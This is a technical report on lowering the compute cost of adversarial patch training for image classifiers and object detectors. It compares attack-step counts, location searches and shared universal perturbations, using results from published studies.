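# Cutting the compute cost of generating adversarial patches during training

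## Why optimizing a patch for every batch is expensive

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set freely to make a vision model fail. Most research on adversarial attacks deals with faint noise spread over the whole image. A patch is plainly visible but leaves the rest of the image alone, so an attacker can print it and use it outside the laboratory. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a printed patch on a table next to a banana. The image classifier VGG16 labeled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward. Patches also work against object detectors, which draw a box around each person, car or traffic light in a scene. A patch can make a detector miss real objects or detect objects that do not exist.

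Attackers make an adversarial patch by starting from noise or an ordinary picture and using an optimization procedure to adjust the pixels until the model's error is as large as they can get it. An image-specific patch is optimized on one image and only needs to work there, while a universal patch is a single pattern optimized to work on many images. Brown and colleagues made a universal patch, which someone can compute once and post online for anyone to use in scenes its maker never saw.

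The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it the right answer on the attacked images. This is called patch training when the attacks are patches. It requires a lot of compute because the patches have to fit the current model, which changes with every batch of training images, and generating new patches takes far more computation than the training update that uses them.

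### Two versions of the problem

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. A model with weights $\theta$ has a loss $L$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and the loss grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small, as ordinary training does, but it measures the loss after an attacker has made it as large as the attack's constraints allow. This is called a "min-max problem" because it is a minimization with a maximization inside it.

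For patches, let $A(x,\delta,r)$ be the image $x$ with the patch pixels $\delta$ pasted over it at placement $r$. With one patch per image, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta,\,r}\; L\big(\theta,\,A(x,\delta,r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

From the inside out: the attacker picks the worst patch and the worst place for each image separately, the resulting losses go into an average, and the trainer adjusts the weights to bring that average down. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on this problem, with a second term for clean images. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, took on the universal version:

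$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,A(x,\delta,r),\,y\big)\Big].$$

A universal patch must maximize the expected loss over the whole dataset and over random placements, because the attacker chooses its pixels before knowing which image they will land on, or where. This takes much more computation than optimizing a patch for one image. One image gives the exact gradient (the direction in which to change the pixels) for an image-specific patch, but a small batch gives only a noisy estimate for a universal patch, so the attacker needs many steps, each on fresh images. When Metzen and colleagues tested their finished models, they used 2,500 steps with 64 images per step, or 160,000 image evaluations for one patch. By comparison, Rao and colleagues used 25 steps for each image-specific patch during training.

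A defender may be able to avoid the compute needed to optimize universal patches by training on image-specific patches instead. A universal patch uses one pattern for every image, so on average it can never do more damage than the best separate pattern for each image. A model that fully resists image-specific patches therefore resists universal ones too. Rao and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong either on its own or because of the attack. Universal patches aimed at one class produced a robust error of 74.8% on an ordinary model and 9.1% on a model trained with image-specific patches.

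However, the guarantee applies to the true maximum, which training only approximates. Metzen and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, using image-specific patches optimized for five attack steps each. Its accuracy was 57% on clean images and 6% under their strongest universal attacks. Their patches were larger than Rao's (14% of the image versus 6%) and their test attacks were much longer, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, image-specific patches made with so few steps evidently cannot always replace universal patches in training.

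In both versions, the inner solution quickly goes out of date. The trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the patched images, which weakens the patch that had been the worst, and another patch becomes the worst instead. Strictly speaking, the maximization has to start again after every update, which is why Metzen and colleagues call direct minimization of the universal problem intractable. But a single update changes the weights only a little, so the new problem is similar to the old one, and much of the work on saving compute relies on this similarity.

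### Counting passes

In a forward pass, a neural network processes images layer by layer to compute predictions and a loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back towards the input to compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight or pixel changed slightly. Training uses the weight gradients to reduce the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the pixel gradients to increase it.

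The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the rules allow per pixel, and every pixel moves by that full amount, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move with a smaller step $\alpha$ and clips the result to the allowed range each time. In the patch version that Rao and colleagues used, step $t$ is

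$$\delta^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\, m\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L\big)\Big),$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Clipping keeps the pixels between black and full brightness, and that is the only limit on what the patch may look like. Each step starts from the pixels that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Extra processors can share out the images in a batch, but they cannot run step 12 before step 11.

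Every attack step needs a complete forward and backward pass, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put its cost at about that of the pass that updates the weights. If $F$ and $B$ are the times for one forward and one backward pass over a batch, then $K$ attack steps and one model update take

$$K(F+B) + (F+B) = (K+1)(F+B),$$

against $F+B$ for ordinary training. Patch training with $K$ steps thus costs about $K+1$ times as much. The table of passes in *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, follows the same count: three forward and three backward passes per batch for two-step PGD, eleven of each for ten-step PGD.

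Measured times are somewhat lower than the formula's estimates. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, a ratio of 6.9 rather than 8. On the harder CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes and training with two steps took 2,053, a ratio of 2.5 rather than 3. Metzen and colleagues' meta adversarial training, with five steps, took about two days, while standard training took 11 hours. Most of the gap is probably because an attack step can skip the weight gradients and each batch is loaded only once, however many steps follow. Training time still grows with $K$, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) describes adversarial training as needing roughly $K$ times as much compute as ordinary training.

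Rao and colleagues used $K=25$ attack steps. With a fresh patch for every image in the batch, one update would take 25 + 1 = 26 times the compute of an ordinary one. They attacked only half of each batch, so each attack step processed half as many images, and the total fell to 0.5 × 25 + 1 = 13.5 times. At that rate, a model that normally trains in a day would need almost two weeks. Attacking a smaller share reduces the compute further, and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) does this for PGD in general, perturbing only the images that lie near the model's decision boundary or matter most to the weight update.

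### What multiplies the count

The factor of 13.5 covers only optimizing the patch's pixels. Some patch positions also increase the model's loss more than others. Rao and colleagues searched for them greedily: after each attack step, they tried shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, computed the loss for each shift, and kept the best one. This adds four forward passes to the one already in each step, for five times as many in total. Trying a single random direction instead doubles the number of forward passes. The number of backward passes stays the same, so total time grows by less than these factors, but at $K=25$ the full search still takes 125 forward and 25 backward passes on the attacked images for each weight update.

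PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and which peak it reaches depends on where it started, so a careful attacker restarts it from several different patches and keeps the result with the highest loss. With $R$ runs, $K$ becomes $R \times K$. Restarts make little difference for faint image-wide noise. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. Restarts can matter much more for patches. Against one of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifiers, going from 3 to 30 restarts of a 100-step attack raised robust error from 18.1% to 33.0%. A defender who trains with a single run per patch, as they did, is therefore training on weaker patches than an attacker can find with more restarts.

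For object detectors, the computation can also grow with the number of objects, because a street scene may hold a dozen people and each of them may carry a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *PBCAT* that the method of Rao and colleagues, which was built for classifiers, would need $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes per model update, with $n$ objects, $k$ attack steps and $t$ candidate positions. Ten objects, 25 steps and four positions would take 1,250 passes. Li and colleagues call this much computation prohibitive. The factor $n$ arises because the method searches for a position separately for each object. One backward pass yields the pixel gradients for every patch in the image at once, and their own method uses this to need only one pass regardless of the number of objects.

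Patches meant for physical use also take more computation to optimize. A printed patch has to work from a distance, at a tilt and in poor light, so attackers optimize its average effect over random changes. Brown and colleagues varied location, scale and rotation; *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in aerial images, varies size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise. Rotating or dimming a patch takes almost no computation compared with a pass through the network. But each attack step uses only a sample of the possible conditions, which makes the gradient noisier, so the attacker needs more steps, or more images per step, to find a pattern that works in all of them.

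### A strong universal attack before every update

Metzen and colleagues report enough of their settings to estimate how much compute universal patch training would take if implemented literally. The estimate below is this report's own calculation from those settings, not a measurement.

Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images. In batches of 128, one epoch (one run through the data) takes about 781 model updates, and the full 75 epochs take about 58,600. Standard training took 11 hours on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, or 0.68 seconds per update. An attack step on 64 images handles half a batch, so it takes about 0.34 seconds, and the 2,500 steps of the test attack take about 14 minutes. That is little time for testing a finished model, but running the same attack before each of the 58,600 updates would take roughly 570 days.

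The cost formula gives the same result: 0.5 × 2,500 + 1 = 1,251 times ordinary training. A newer processor would shorten the 11 hours and the 570 days by the same factor, so the ratio would not change. The ratio depends on the number of steps per update. With 100 steps, training would take about 23 days, and with five steps about a day and a half.

In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) wrote that conventional adversarial training is "not achievable for patch attacks". They argued that it would take too much compute, because a patch can go in too many places and producing new patches at each iteration is infeasible. They added that patched images differ so much from natural ones that training on them would harm accuracy on clean images.

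The 570-day figure supports only the narrower claim that almost no one can solve the universal problem from scratch, to the standard of a serious test, before every update. The survey's version is too strong. Image-specific patches at 25 steps take 13.5 times as much compute as ordinary training before any location search, which is manageable on a small dataset though painful on a large one, and Rao and colleagues had trained this way two years before the survey. The number of possible placements doesn't prove the survey's claim either. In Rao and colleagues' setup, an 8×8 patch must stay clear of the central 10×10 pixels of a 32×32 image, which leaves 336 positions, and neither random placement nor a greedy search has to try them all. The worry about losing clean accuracy is separate from compute, and the evidence for it is mixed. Rao and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassified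 9.7% of clean test images, while the one they trained with full location search misclassified 8.8%, but Li and colleagues saw a slight loss of clean accuracy in their detectors.

### Why new patches are the test

Compute is easy to save when nobody checks what the model has learned, and the proper check is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defense is complete, using knowledge of that defense, and limited only by the agreed rules of the attack (for a patch, its size and where it may go). For patch training, this means holding the finished weights fixed and optimizing new patches against them. If the developer then changes the model, the attack has to start over.

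Resistance to the training patches can't replace this test. Training lowers the loss on exactly those patches, so the model is almost certain to do well on them, even if other patches still work. An attacker can also run a longer attack than the defender, who has to generate patches at every update, because the attacker only has to target one fixed model. One model that Rao and colleagues trained with 25-step patches at random positions had a robust error of 16.7% against new 25-step patches and 18.1% against 100-step patches. The error rose to 37.9% at 500 steps and 57.2% at 1,000 steps. An evaluation that stopped at 100 steps would have reported less than a third of the error found at 1,000 steps.

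*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses, even though their developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defenses, most of which locate and remove the patch instead of hardening the detector, and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them. A low error after low-compute training is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it is reported with the number of steps and restarts used in the attack.

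### The shortcuts

One way to save compute does not carry over to patches. Johnson and Rim drop the inner attack altogether and penalize the network for reacting strongly along certain sensitive directions, at the price of about 2.8 PGD steps. Their method matched 40-step training on handwritten digits, but only for very small perturbations, and a patch overwrites its pixels completely. The attempts to make patch training itself cheaper keep the attack and economize on it:

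- The trainer can lower $K$, in the extreme to a single FGSM step, at the risk of catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in which the model resists one-step attacks and fails against longer ones.
- The location search can shrink to one trial move per step, or give way to random placement.
- One universal patch can stay in use for the whole of training and receive a single attack step per model update.
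- A stored set of patches can evolve with the model, so that each attack starts from a patch that is already strong and needs only a few steps.
- The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the pixel gradients, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced for image-wide noise and Li and colleagues brought to patches on detectors.
- Developers can optimize a pool of patches before training and reuse it without change; *IPG* (2025) presents a method for generating patches for such training.
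- Training can go in rounds, as in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), where the detector trains on the current patches and the attacker then optimizes new ones against the hardened detector.
- A second network can learn to produce patches directly, which replaces the step-by-step optimization of each patch with one forward pass through that network.

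## Fewer attack steps or a cheaper location search: tests on small classifiers

Training on adversarial patches requires improving the patch's pixels and finding a damaging place to put it for every attacked image. A developer can reduce the computation for either task. Two studies from 2019 and 2020 are still the most direct evidence on which cut does less harm, although both used small datasets and even smaller test sets.

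### A grey rectangle first, then PGD

The thorough way to find the worst patch is to run PGD at every possible position and keep the result with the highest loss. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, considered this too slow and separated the two jobs:

1. Put a plain grey rectangle at each position on a grid over the image, and run a forward pass each time to get the loss.
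2. Pick the position where the loss was highest.
3. Leave the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, for between 7 and 50 steps.

PGD now runs only once per image. However, a grey rectangle only hides part of the image, whereas an optimized patch also adds misleading content. Li and Ji (2021) pointed out in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* that the most damaging location for the rectangle may not be the most damaging one for the optimized patch.

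The grid search also takes many forward passes. Wu and colleagues tried every fifth pixel in 224×224 photographs of faces and every second pixel in 32×32 images of traffic signs. A 70×70 rectangle therefore has 31 × 31 = 961 possible grid positions in a face image, and a 7×7 rectangle has 13 × 13 = 169 in a sign image.

Their cheaper version shortens the list before any rectangle goes onto the image. One forward and one backward pass on the clean image give the gradient of the loss for every pixel. For each grid position $r$, they add up the squared gradients of the pixels $x_i$ that the rectangle would cover:

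$$s(r)=\sum_{i\in r}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

A high sum means that small changes in that region move the loss a lot. Computing the sums takes no further passes through the network. Only the $C$ positions with the highest sums get the grey-rectangle test, with $C=30$ for faces and $C=10$ for signs. The search then takes 31 forward passes instead of 961 for a face, and 11 instead of 169 for a sign, plus one backward pass in each case. (PBCAT, the detector method, uses gradients in a related way to choose sub-patches.)

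The shortlist is a guess, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny pixel changes, while a patch replaces the pixels outright. Li and Ji tested it by attacking undefended classifiers for faces, traffic signs and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) with patches that covered 1% to 10% of the image. The shortlist's attack success rate was never more than 2.2 percentage points below that of the full search.

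The shortlist's overall compute saving depends on the number of PGD steps that follow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) equates ten PGD steps with about 20 forward passes, or about two passes per step. At that rate, a face patch with 50 PGD steps takes about 1,061 forward passes with the full search and 132 with the shortlist, an eightfold reduction. For a sign patch with 30 steps, the shortlist reduces the total from 229 to 72. Most of the remaining compute goes to PGD, so any further saving has to come from using fewer steps.

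The gain in measured time is smaller. Li and Ji timed attacks on 470 face images with 50 steps each. PGD alone took 108 seconds, PGD with the shortlist 129, and PGD with the full search 249. The shortlist cut the search time from about 141 seconds to 21 but only roughly halved the total. The likely reason is that a grey-rectangle pass is much quicker than its share of the count suggests, because it stores nothing for a backward pass and the positions can be tested in parallel.

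Wu and colleagues also saved compute by fine-tuning on patches for only five epochs, compared with 30 for the models they trained against image-wide noise. If each of the 3,178 training faces received a new patch every epoch, training needed about 16,000 patches. Rao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images and attacked half of each batch, which comes to five million patches. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, but the compute needed for patch training scales with the number of epochs just as it does with the number of attack steps.

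### The price of the shortlist

Wu and colleagues tested the sign classifier with a sticker attack on stop signs, in which the attacker optimizes several small rectangles at fixed places on the sign. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier recognized 25% of the signs, and a classifier trained against image-wide noise recognized 42.5%. Accuracy was 90.5% after patch training with the full search and 84% after patch training with the shortlist.

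The price of the cheaper search therefore looks like six or seven points. But the test set contained just 40 stop signs, so the gap amounts to fewer than three signs. Both scores are also the best among eight settings. The full set of results after 1,000 attack steps is less tidy:

| Rectangle in training | Location search | 7 PGD steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
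| 7×7 | full | 85% | 79% | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| 7×7 | shortlist | 79.5% | 83% | 84% | 81.5% |
| 10×5 | full | 71% | 85% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| 10×5 | shortlist | 78% | 80.5% | 81% | 81.5% |

Averaged over the eight settings, the full search scored 81.9% and the shortlist 81.1%. With the 10×5 rectangle, the full search fell from 85% at 20 PGD steps to 73.5% at 50, even though more steps should produce stronger training patches. Swings of that size suggest that much of the variation in the table is noise. The shortlist reduced accuracy on unattacked signs less than the full search did. Across all 16 sign types, the 7×7 classifiers trained with 30 steps scored 95.8% with the shortlist and 92.5% with the full search, compared with 98.7% for the undefended classifier.

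The same table gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using fewer attack steps. With the shortlist, going from 30 steps to 7 lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the square and by 3 for the oblong rectangle, while the compute per patch fell from about 72 forward passes to 26.

Results against universal patches were also mixed. With patches covering 10% of a traffic sign image, the 7×7 classifier trained with 30 PGD steps scored 88.4% with the shortlist and 82.9% with the full search. On faces, with patches covering 20% of the image, the full search scored higher when the training rectangle was 100×50 (81.2% to 57.5%), but the shortlist scored higher when it was 70×70 (92.2% to 63.2%).

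Li and Ji later trained both versions themselves, and the full search did better on all three of their datasets. It scored 85.9% against 81.9% on faces with adversarial eyeglass frames, 90.8% against 82.8% on stop signs with stickers, and 50.6% against 47.3% on ImageNet with patches covering 5% of the image. The ImageNet comparison is the strongest evidence because the validation set has 50,000 images. The loss of a few points therefore seems real, but it is modest for a search that uses a small fraction of the compute.

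These experiments do not show how well training with the shortlist protects against an attacker who also chooses the position. The eyeglass frames and stickers were in fixed positions, and the universal patches were placed at random. A classifier trained only on patches at the shortlisted positions might be vulnerable elsewhere, and an adaptive attacker would search for such positions.

### Moving the patch while optimizing it

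Rao and colleagues did test against attackers who move the patch. Their training attack also avoids Li and Ji's objection to the grey rectangle, because it uses the actual patch to search for a position. Each trial shift of the patch adds one forward pass to an attack step, so trying one random direction doubles the number of forward passes and trying all four multiplies it by five.

Rao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer convolutional network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. All patches measured 8×8 pixels. The training patches were placed at one fixed position, at random positions, or at random starting positions from which the attack tried moving them in one or four directions per step. Every version used 25 attack steps by default.

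The main evaluation used new patches optimized against each finished model in 33 runs per image, 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000. An image counted as an error if any run succeeded. The evaluation covered the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 1,273 images of GTSRB.

Location search takes extra passes, so they also compared the methods with 50 forward passes for every training attack. This allowed 50 steps at fixed or random positions, 25 steps with one trial direction, or 10 steps with four. The table combines both experiments and gives the robust error (lower is better) against an attacker who tries all four directions. The compute column counts a backward pass to the pixels as one forward pass, which matches the estimate of two forward passes per attack step.

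| Position of training patches | Attack steps | Forward + backward passes | Compute per patch | CIFAR-10 error | GTSRB error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25 | 25 + 25 | 50 | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Random | 25 | 25 + 25 | 50 | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| One trial direction | 25 | 50 + 25 | 75 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Four trial directions | 25 | 125 + 25 | 150 | 45.1% | 10.6% |
| Fixed | 50 | 50 + 50 | 100 | 76.9% | 91.6% |
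| Random | 50 | 50 + 50 | 100 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Four trial directions | 10 | 50 + 10 | 60 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

The undefended models had errors of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on GTSRB.

Placing training patches at a fixed position takes exactly as much compute as placing them randomly and protects the model far less. On GTSRB, the model trained with a fixed position had a higher error (93.9%) than one trained on patches of pure noise at random positions (79.9%), which needed no attack steps. On CIFAR-10, however, noise patches were not an adequate substitute for optimized ones and left the error at 99.9%.

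When each variant uses 25 attack steps, the four-direction search looks worthwhile on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the error from 63.3% to 45.1%. Trying a single direction barely lowered the error there. On GTSRB, a single direction gave all of the benefit, and the other three only added computation.

Giving each method the same amount of compute reversed the result on CIFAR-10. Random placement with 50 steps had an error of 35.7%, compared with 62.8% for one trial direction with 25 steps and 56.5% for four directions with 10. On GTSRB, one direction with 25 steps had the lowest error, at 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random placement and 23.2% for four directions. On each dataset, the same method had the lowest error under all four of the attacker's placement methods.

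The comparison favors random placement, however, because Rao and colleagues equalized only the forward passes. Random placement also used 50 backward passes, one direction used 25 and four directions used 10, for totals of 100, 75 and 60 passes. A fair comparison for four directions with 10 steps would be random placement with about 30 steps, which they did not train. The error with random placement was 63.3% at 25 steps and 35.7% at 50, so at 30 steps it could have been above or below the 56.5% for four directions.

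Comparisons across the two experiments avoid this problem. On CIFAR-10, random placement with 50 steps beat four directions with 25 steps by 35.7% to 45.1%, using two thirds of the compute. On GTSRB, one direction with 25 steps beat random placement with 50 steps by 10.4% to 20.0%, using three quarters of the compute. In both cases the training run that used less compute produced the more robust model, so the number of backward passes cannot explain the result.

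These results suggest saving compute on the location search rather than on attack steps. The best model on each dataset came from searching one direction instead of four, or placing patches at random, while keeping or raising the number of steps. Keeping four directions but cutting the steps from 25 to 10 raised the error from 45.1% to 56.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.6% to 23.2% on GTSRB. It is unclear why some search helped on the GTSRB signs but not on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Based on the poor result with a fixed position, Rao and colleagues suggested that location may matter more than patch content on GTSRB.

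The smaller differences are unreliable. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone is about three points either way. Rao and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown and may be larger. On GTSRB, the error rose from 16.4% to 20.0% when the steps were doubled with random placement, probably because of chance or some quirk of the training. The gaps of 20 points or more on CIFAR-10 are much too large to be sampling error.

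On CIFAR-10, extra attack steps help more with patches than experience with image-wide noise would suggest. *TAET* (2025) recommends ten steps for training against image-wide noise as a compromise between robustness and time, since an epoch took 85 seconds with ten steps and 270 with 40. For patches at random positions, going from 25 steps to 50 cut the error by almost half. Neither Wu's group nor Rao's tried a single step.

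### How the attacker's budget changes the result

Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with random placement and 25 steps, and its error reached 57.2% at 1,000 attack steps. In shorter tests with randomly placed patches, the error was 16.4% at 10 steps and 18.1% at 100, so a tester who compared only those two results would normally have concluded, wrongly, that the attack had converged.

Attacks needed fewer steps to expose the weaker models. For the model trained with patches at a fixed position, the figure rose from 31.2% at 10 steps to 43.3% at 100 and 73.9% at 1,000. For the model trained on noise patches, it rose from 54.7% at 10 steps to 93.8% at 100. Short attacks can therefore expose a poor defense but are of little use for ranking good ones.

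A short evaluation attack can hide most of the benefit of searching for patch locations during training. Rao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with 25 attack steps, either placing patches at random or searching for locations with four trial directions, which took three times the attack compute. Under an attack with 50 steps, three restarts and full location search, the error was 25.7% for the model trained with random placement and 24.4% for the one trained with location search, a difference of 1.3 points. Under the 33-run attack, the errors were 63.3% and 45.1%, a difference of 18 points.

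By contrast, the attacker's own location search helped more in the short attack than in the long one. Against the model trained with random placement, moving the patch raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7% in the short attack, but only from 60.9% to 63.3% in the long one. Each restart begins at a new random position, so 33 runs already sample a good part of the border where Rao and colleagues allowed patches, which leaves less for the search to find.

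They also mapped where patches ended up on example images after 1,000 restarts of ten steps each. Against the undefended model, patches could cause an error at nearly every permitted position. Against patch-trained models, the successful patches were concentrated in a few spots, and none of the 1,000 succeeded against the model trained with four trial directions. A location search may therefore be of little use early in training, when almost any position works, and more useful once the model is more robust. If so, it would make sense to start with random placement and add the search later, but neither group tried this.

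### Larger images and later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the equal-compute comparison with optimized patches. Saha, Yu and colleagues came closest in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), where they counted the forward passes of several location searches on datasets up to the size of ImageNet. They trained with blank masks instead of patches. A mask has no pixels to optimize, so all the extra compute goes to the location search.

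They aimed to improve PatchCleanser, a defense that covers parts of the image with masks before classifying it. If a classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks from a suitable set, PatchCleanser guarantees a correct prediction for any patch up to a certain size, whatever its content. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with this guarantee, therefore doesn't depend on how many steps or restarts an attacker uses.

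Saha and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers for ten epochs on images with two masks, placed where they raised the loss most. A set of 36 masks allows 666 distinct combinations. Their greedy search finds the worst single mask, keeps it, and then finds the worst second mask, for a total of 36 + 35 = 71 forward passes. With nine larger masks, it takes 17.

For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image was 77.1% with random masks and 84.1% with the 17-pass search. More passes raised it only slightly, to 84.9% with 71 and 85.1% with all 666. On ImageNet, with 3% patches, certified accuracy was 50.3% with random masks, 55.0% with 17 passes and 57.6% with 71. Saha and colleagues did not report the exhaustive search of 666 combinations on ImageNet.

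A small search thus captured most of the benefit, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' experience with the shortlist. Some search was clearly better than none, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result for patches. But the models trained on random masks used less compute, because they skipped the search passes and did nothing extra instead. Rao and colleagues used the compute saved by random placement for more pixel updates. Blank masks have no pixels to update, so the saved compute could only have gone to more epochs or more images.

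Saha and colleagues also tried placing masks with a saliency map, which uses gradients to mark the regions that most influence a prediction. This took four passes and reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10, giving about a third of the improvement from the 17-pass search. Gradients alone were a weak guide to the worst position, which makes Wu and colleagues' procedure look sensible. It uses gradients only to shortlist positions, then measures the loss at each one.

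The position of a given patch can also matter a great deal on full-size photographs. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made universal patches all over 224×224 ImageNet images. A 50×50 patch at a random position fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 39% of the images that it had classified correctly. On 84% of images, the same patch worked in at least one position.

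They also tested a way of choosing positions that needs no passes through the attacked classifier. A separate segmentation network labels each pixel as object or background, and the patch goes where it covers the most of the object. This raised the success rate from 39% to 46% on the ordinary ResNet-50, and from 36% to 39% on one trained against image-wide noise. The position doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, so a developer could compute it once per image and reuse it throughout training. Kimhi and colleagues attacked only finished models and did not optimize their patches for each image, so the effect on patch training is unknown.

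Not every model has such weak spots. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) compared 33 patch positions on a detector that finds objects in driving footage, and average precision varied by only a few points. A location search during training would have made little difference for this detector.

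## One shared patch updated together with the model

Rao's and Wu's groups optimized new patches for every batch and discarded them after one model update. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues instead kept a single perturbation for the whole dataset and updated it with one attack step per batch while the model trained. These steps added up to about 80,000 in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

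They worked with universal perturbations rather than patches. A universal perturbation is a faint noise pattern that an attacker adds to every image. The min-max problem has the same form for both, and other researchers had considered it infeasible to solve for perturbations too.

### Alternating updates

The main version of the method updates the model and the perturbation in turn:

```
initialize weights w and perturbation δ
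for each batch of images x with labels y:
    g_w ← gradient of the average loss on x + δ, with respect to w
    update w to lower the loss
    g_δ ← gradient of the average loss on x + δ, with respect to δ,
          using the new w
    δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_δ), −ε, ε)
```

The last line is an FGSM step, except that the gradient is averaged over the batch because one pattern has to work on all the images. Each step is as large as the limit $\varepsilon$, so if $\delta$ starts at zero, every pixel of the perturbation is always at $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$ and can go from one extreme to the other in two updates.

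Shafahi and colleagues also tried steps proportional to the gradient, but these were too weak. Accuracy on the perturbed batch was practically the same before and after such a step, so the model was training against a perturbation that hardly changed. Using only the sign of the gradient made a clear difference to that accuracy and produced a more robust model.

With one attack step per batch ($K=1$), training takes twice the compute of ordinary training.

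### Both gradients from one backward pass

The low-cost version avoids the extra passes by taking the perturbation's gradient from the same backward pass as the weight gradients:

```
initialize weights w and perturbation δ
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    g_w, g_δ ← both gradients of the average loss on x + δ,
               from one backward pass
    update w to lower the loss
    δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g_δ), −ε, ε)
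```

Training now takes about as long as it would without an attack. The only difference from the alternating version is that the perturbation's gradient comes from the old weights instead of the new ones, so the perturbation is always one model update behind. Shafahi and colleagues expected this to have little effect, because a universal perturbation hardly depends on which images it was last updated on.

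### Why the attacker's loss needs a cap

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximizes its average over many images can score high by making the model extremely confident about a few mistakes, while most images are still classified correctly. For example, raising the loss by 100 on one image counts as much as raising it by 2 on each of 50 images, although a perturbation that does the latter is far more useful.

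Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss of each image at a value $\beta$:

$$\hat{l}(w,x_i+\delta)=\min\{\,l(w,x_i+\delta),\ \beta\,\}.$$

Once an image's loss reaches the cap, its gradient is zero, so only the remaining images determine the next step. In attacks on an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 9 produced stronger universal perturbations than no cap. The cap was introduced for building attacks, and the paper's pseudocode for training uses the ordinary loss.

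### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a large residual network and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Shafahi and colleagues then optimized new universal perturbations against each finished model. The values in the compute column come from the cost formula.

| Training | Compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal perturbations |
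|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Image-specific, one FGSM step | 2× | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Image-specific, seven PGD steps | 8× | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One shared perturbation, alternating | 2× | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One shared perturbation, low-cost | 1× | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The low-cost model was as robust to universal perturbations as a model trained with seven-step PGD, took about an eighth of the compute to train, and was six points more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues describe it as slightly less robust than the alternating version. But under attack, accuracy fell from its clean level by only 1.7 points for the alternating model, compared with 7.4 points for the low-cost model.

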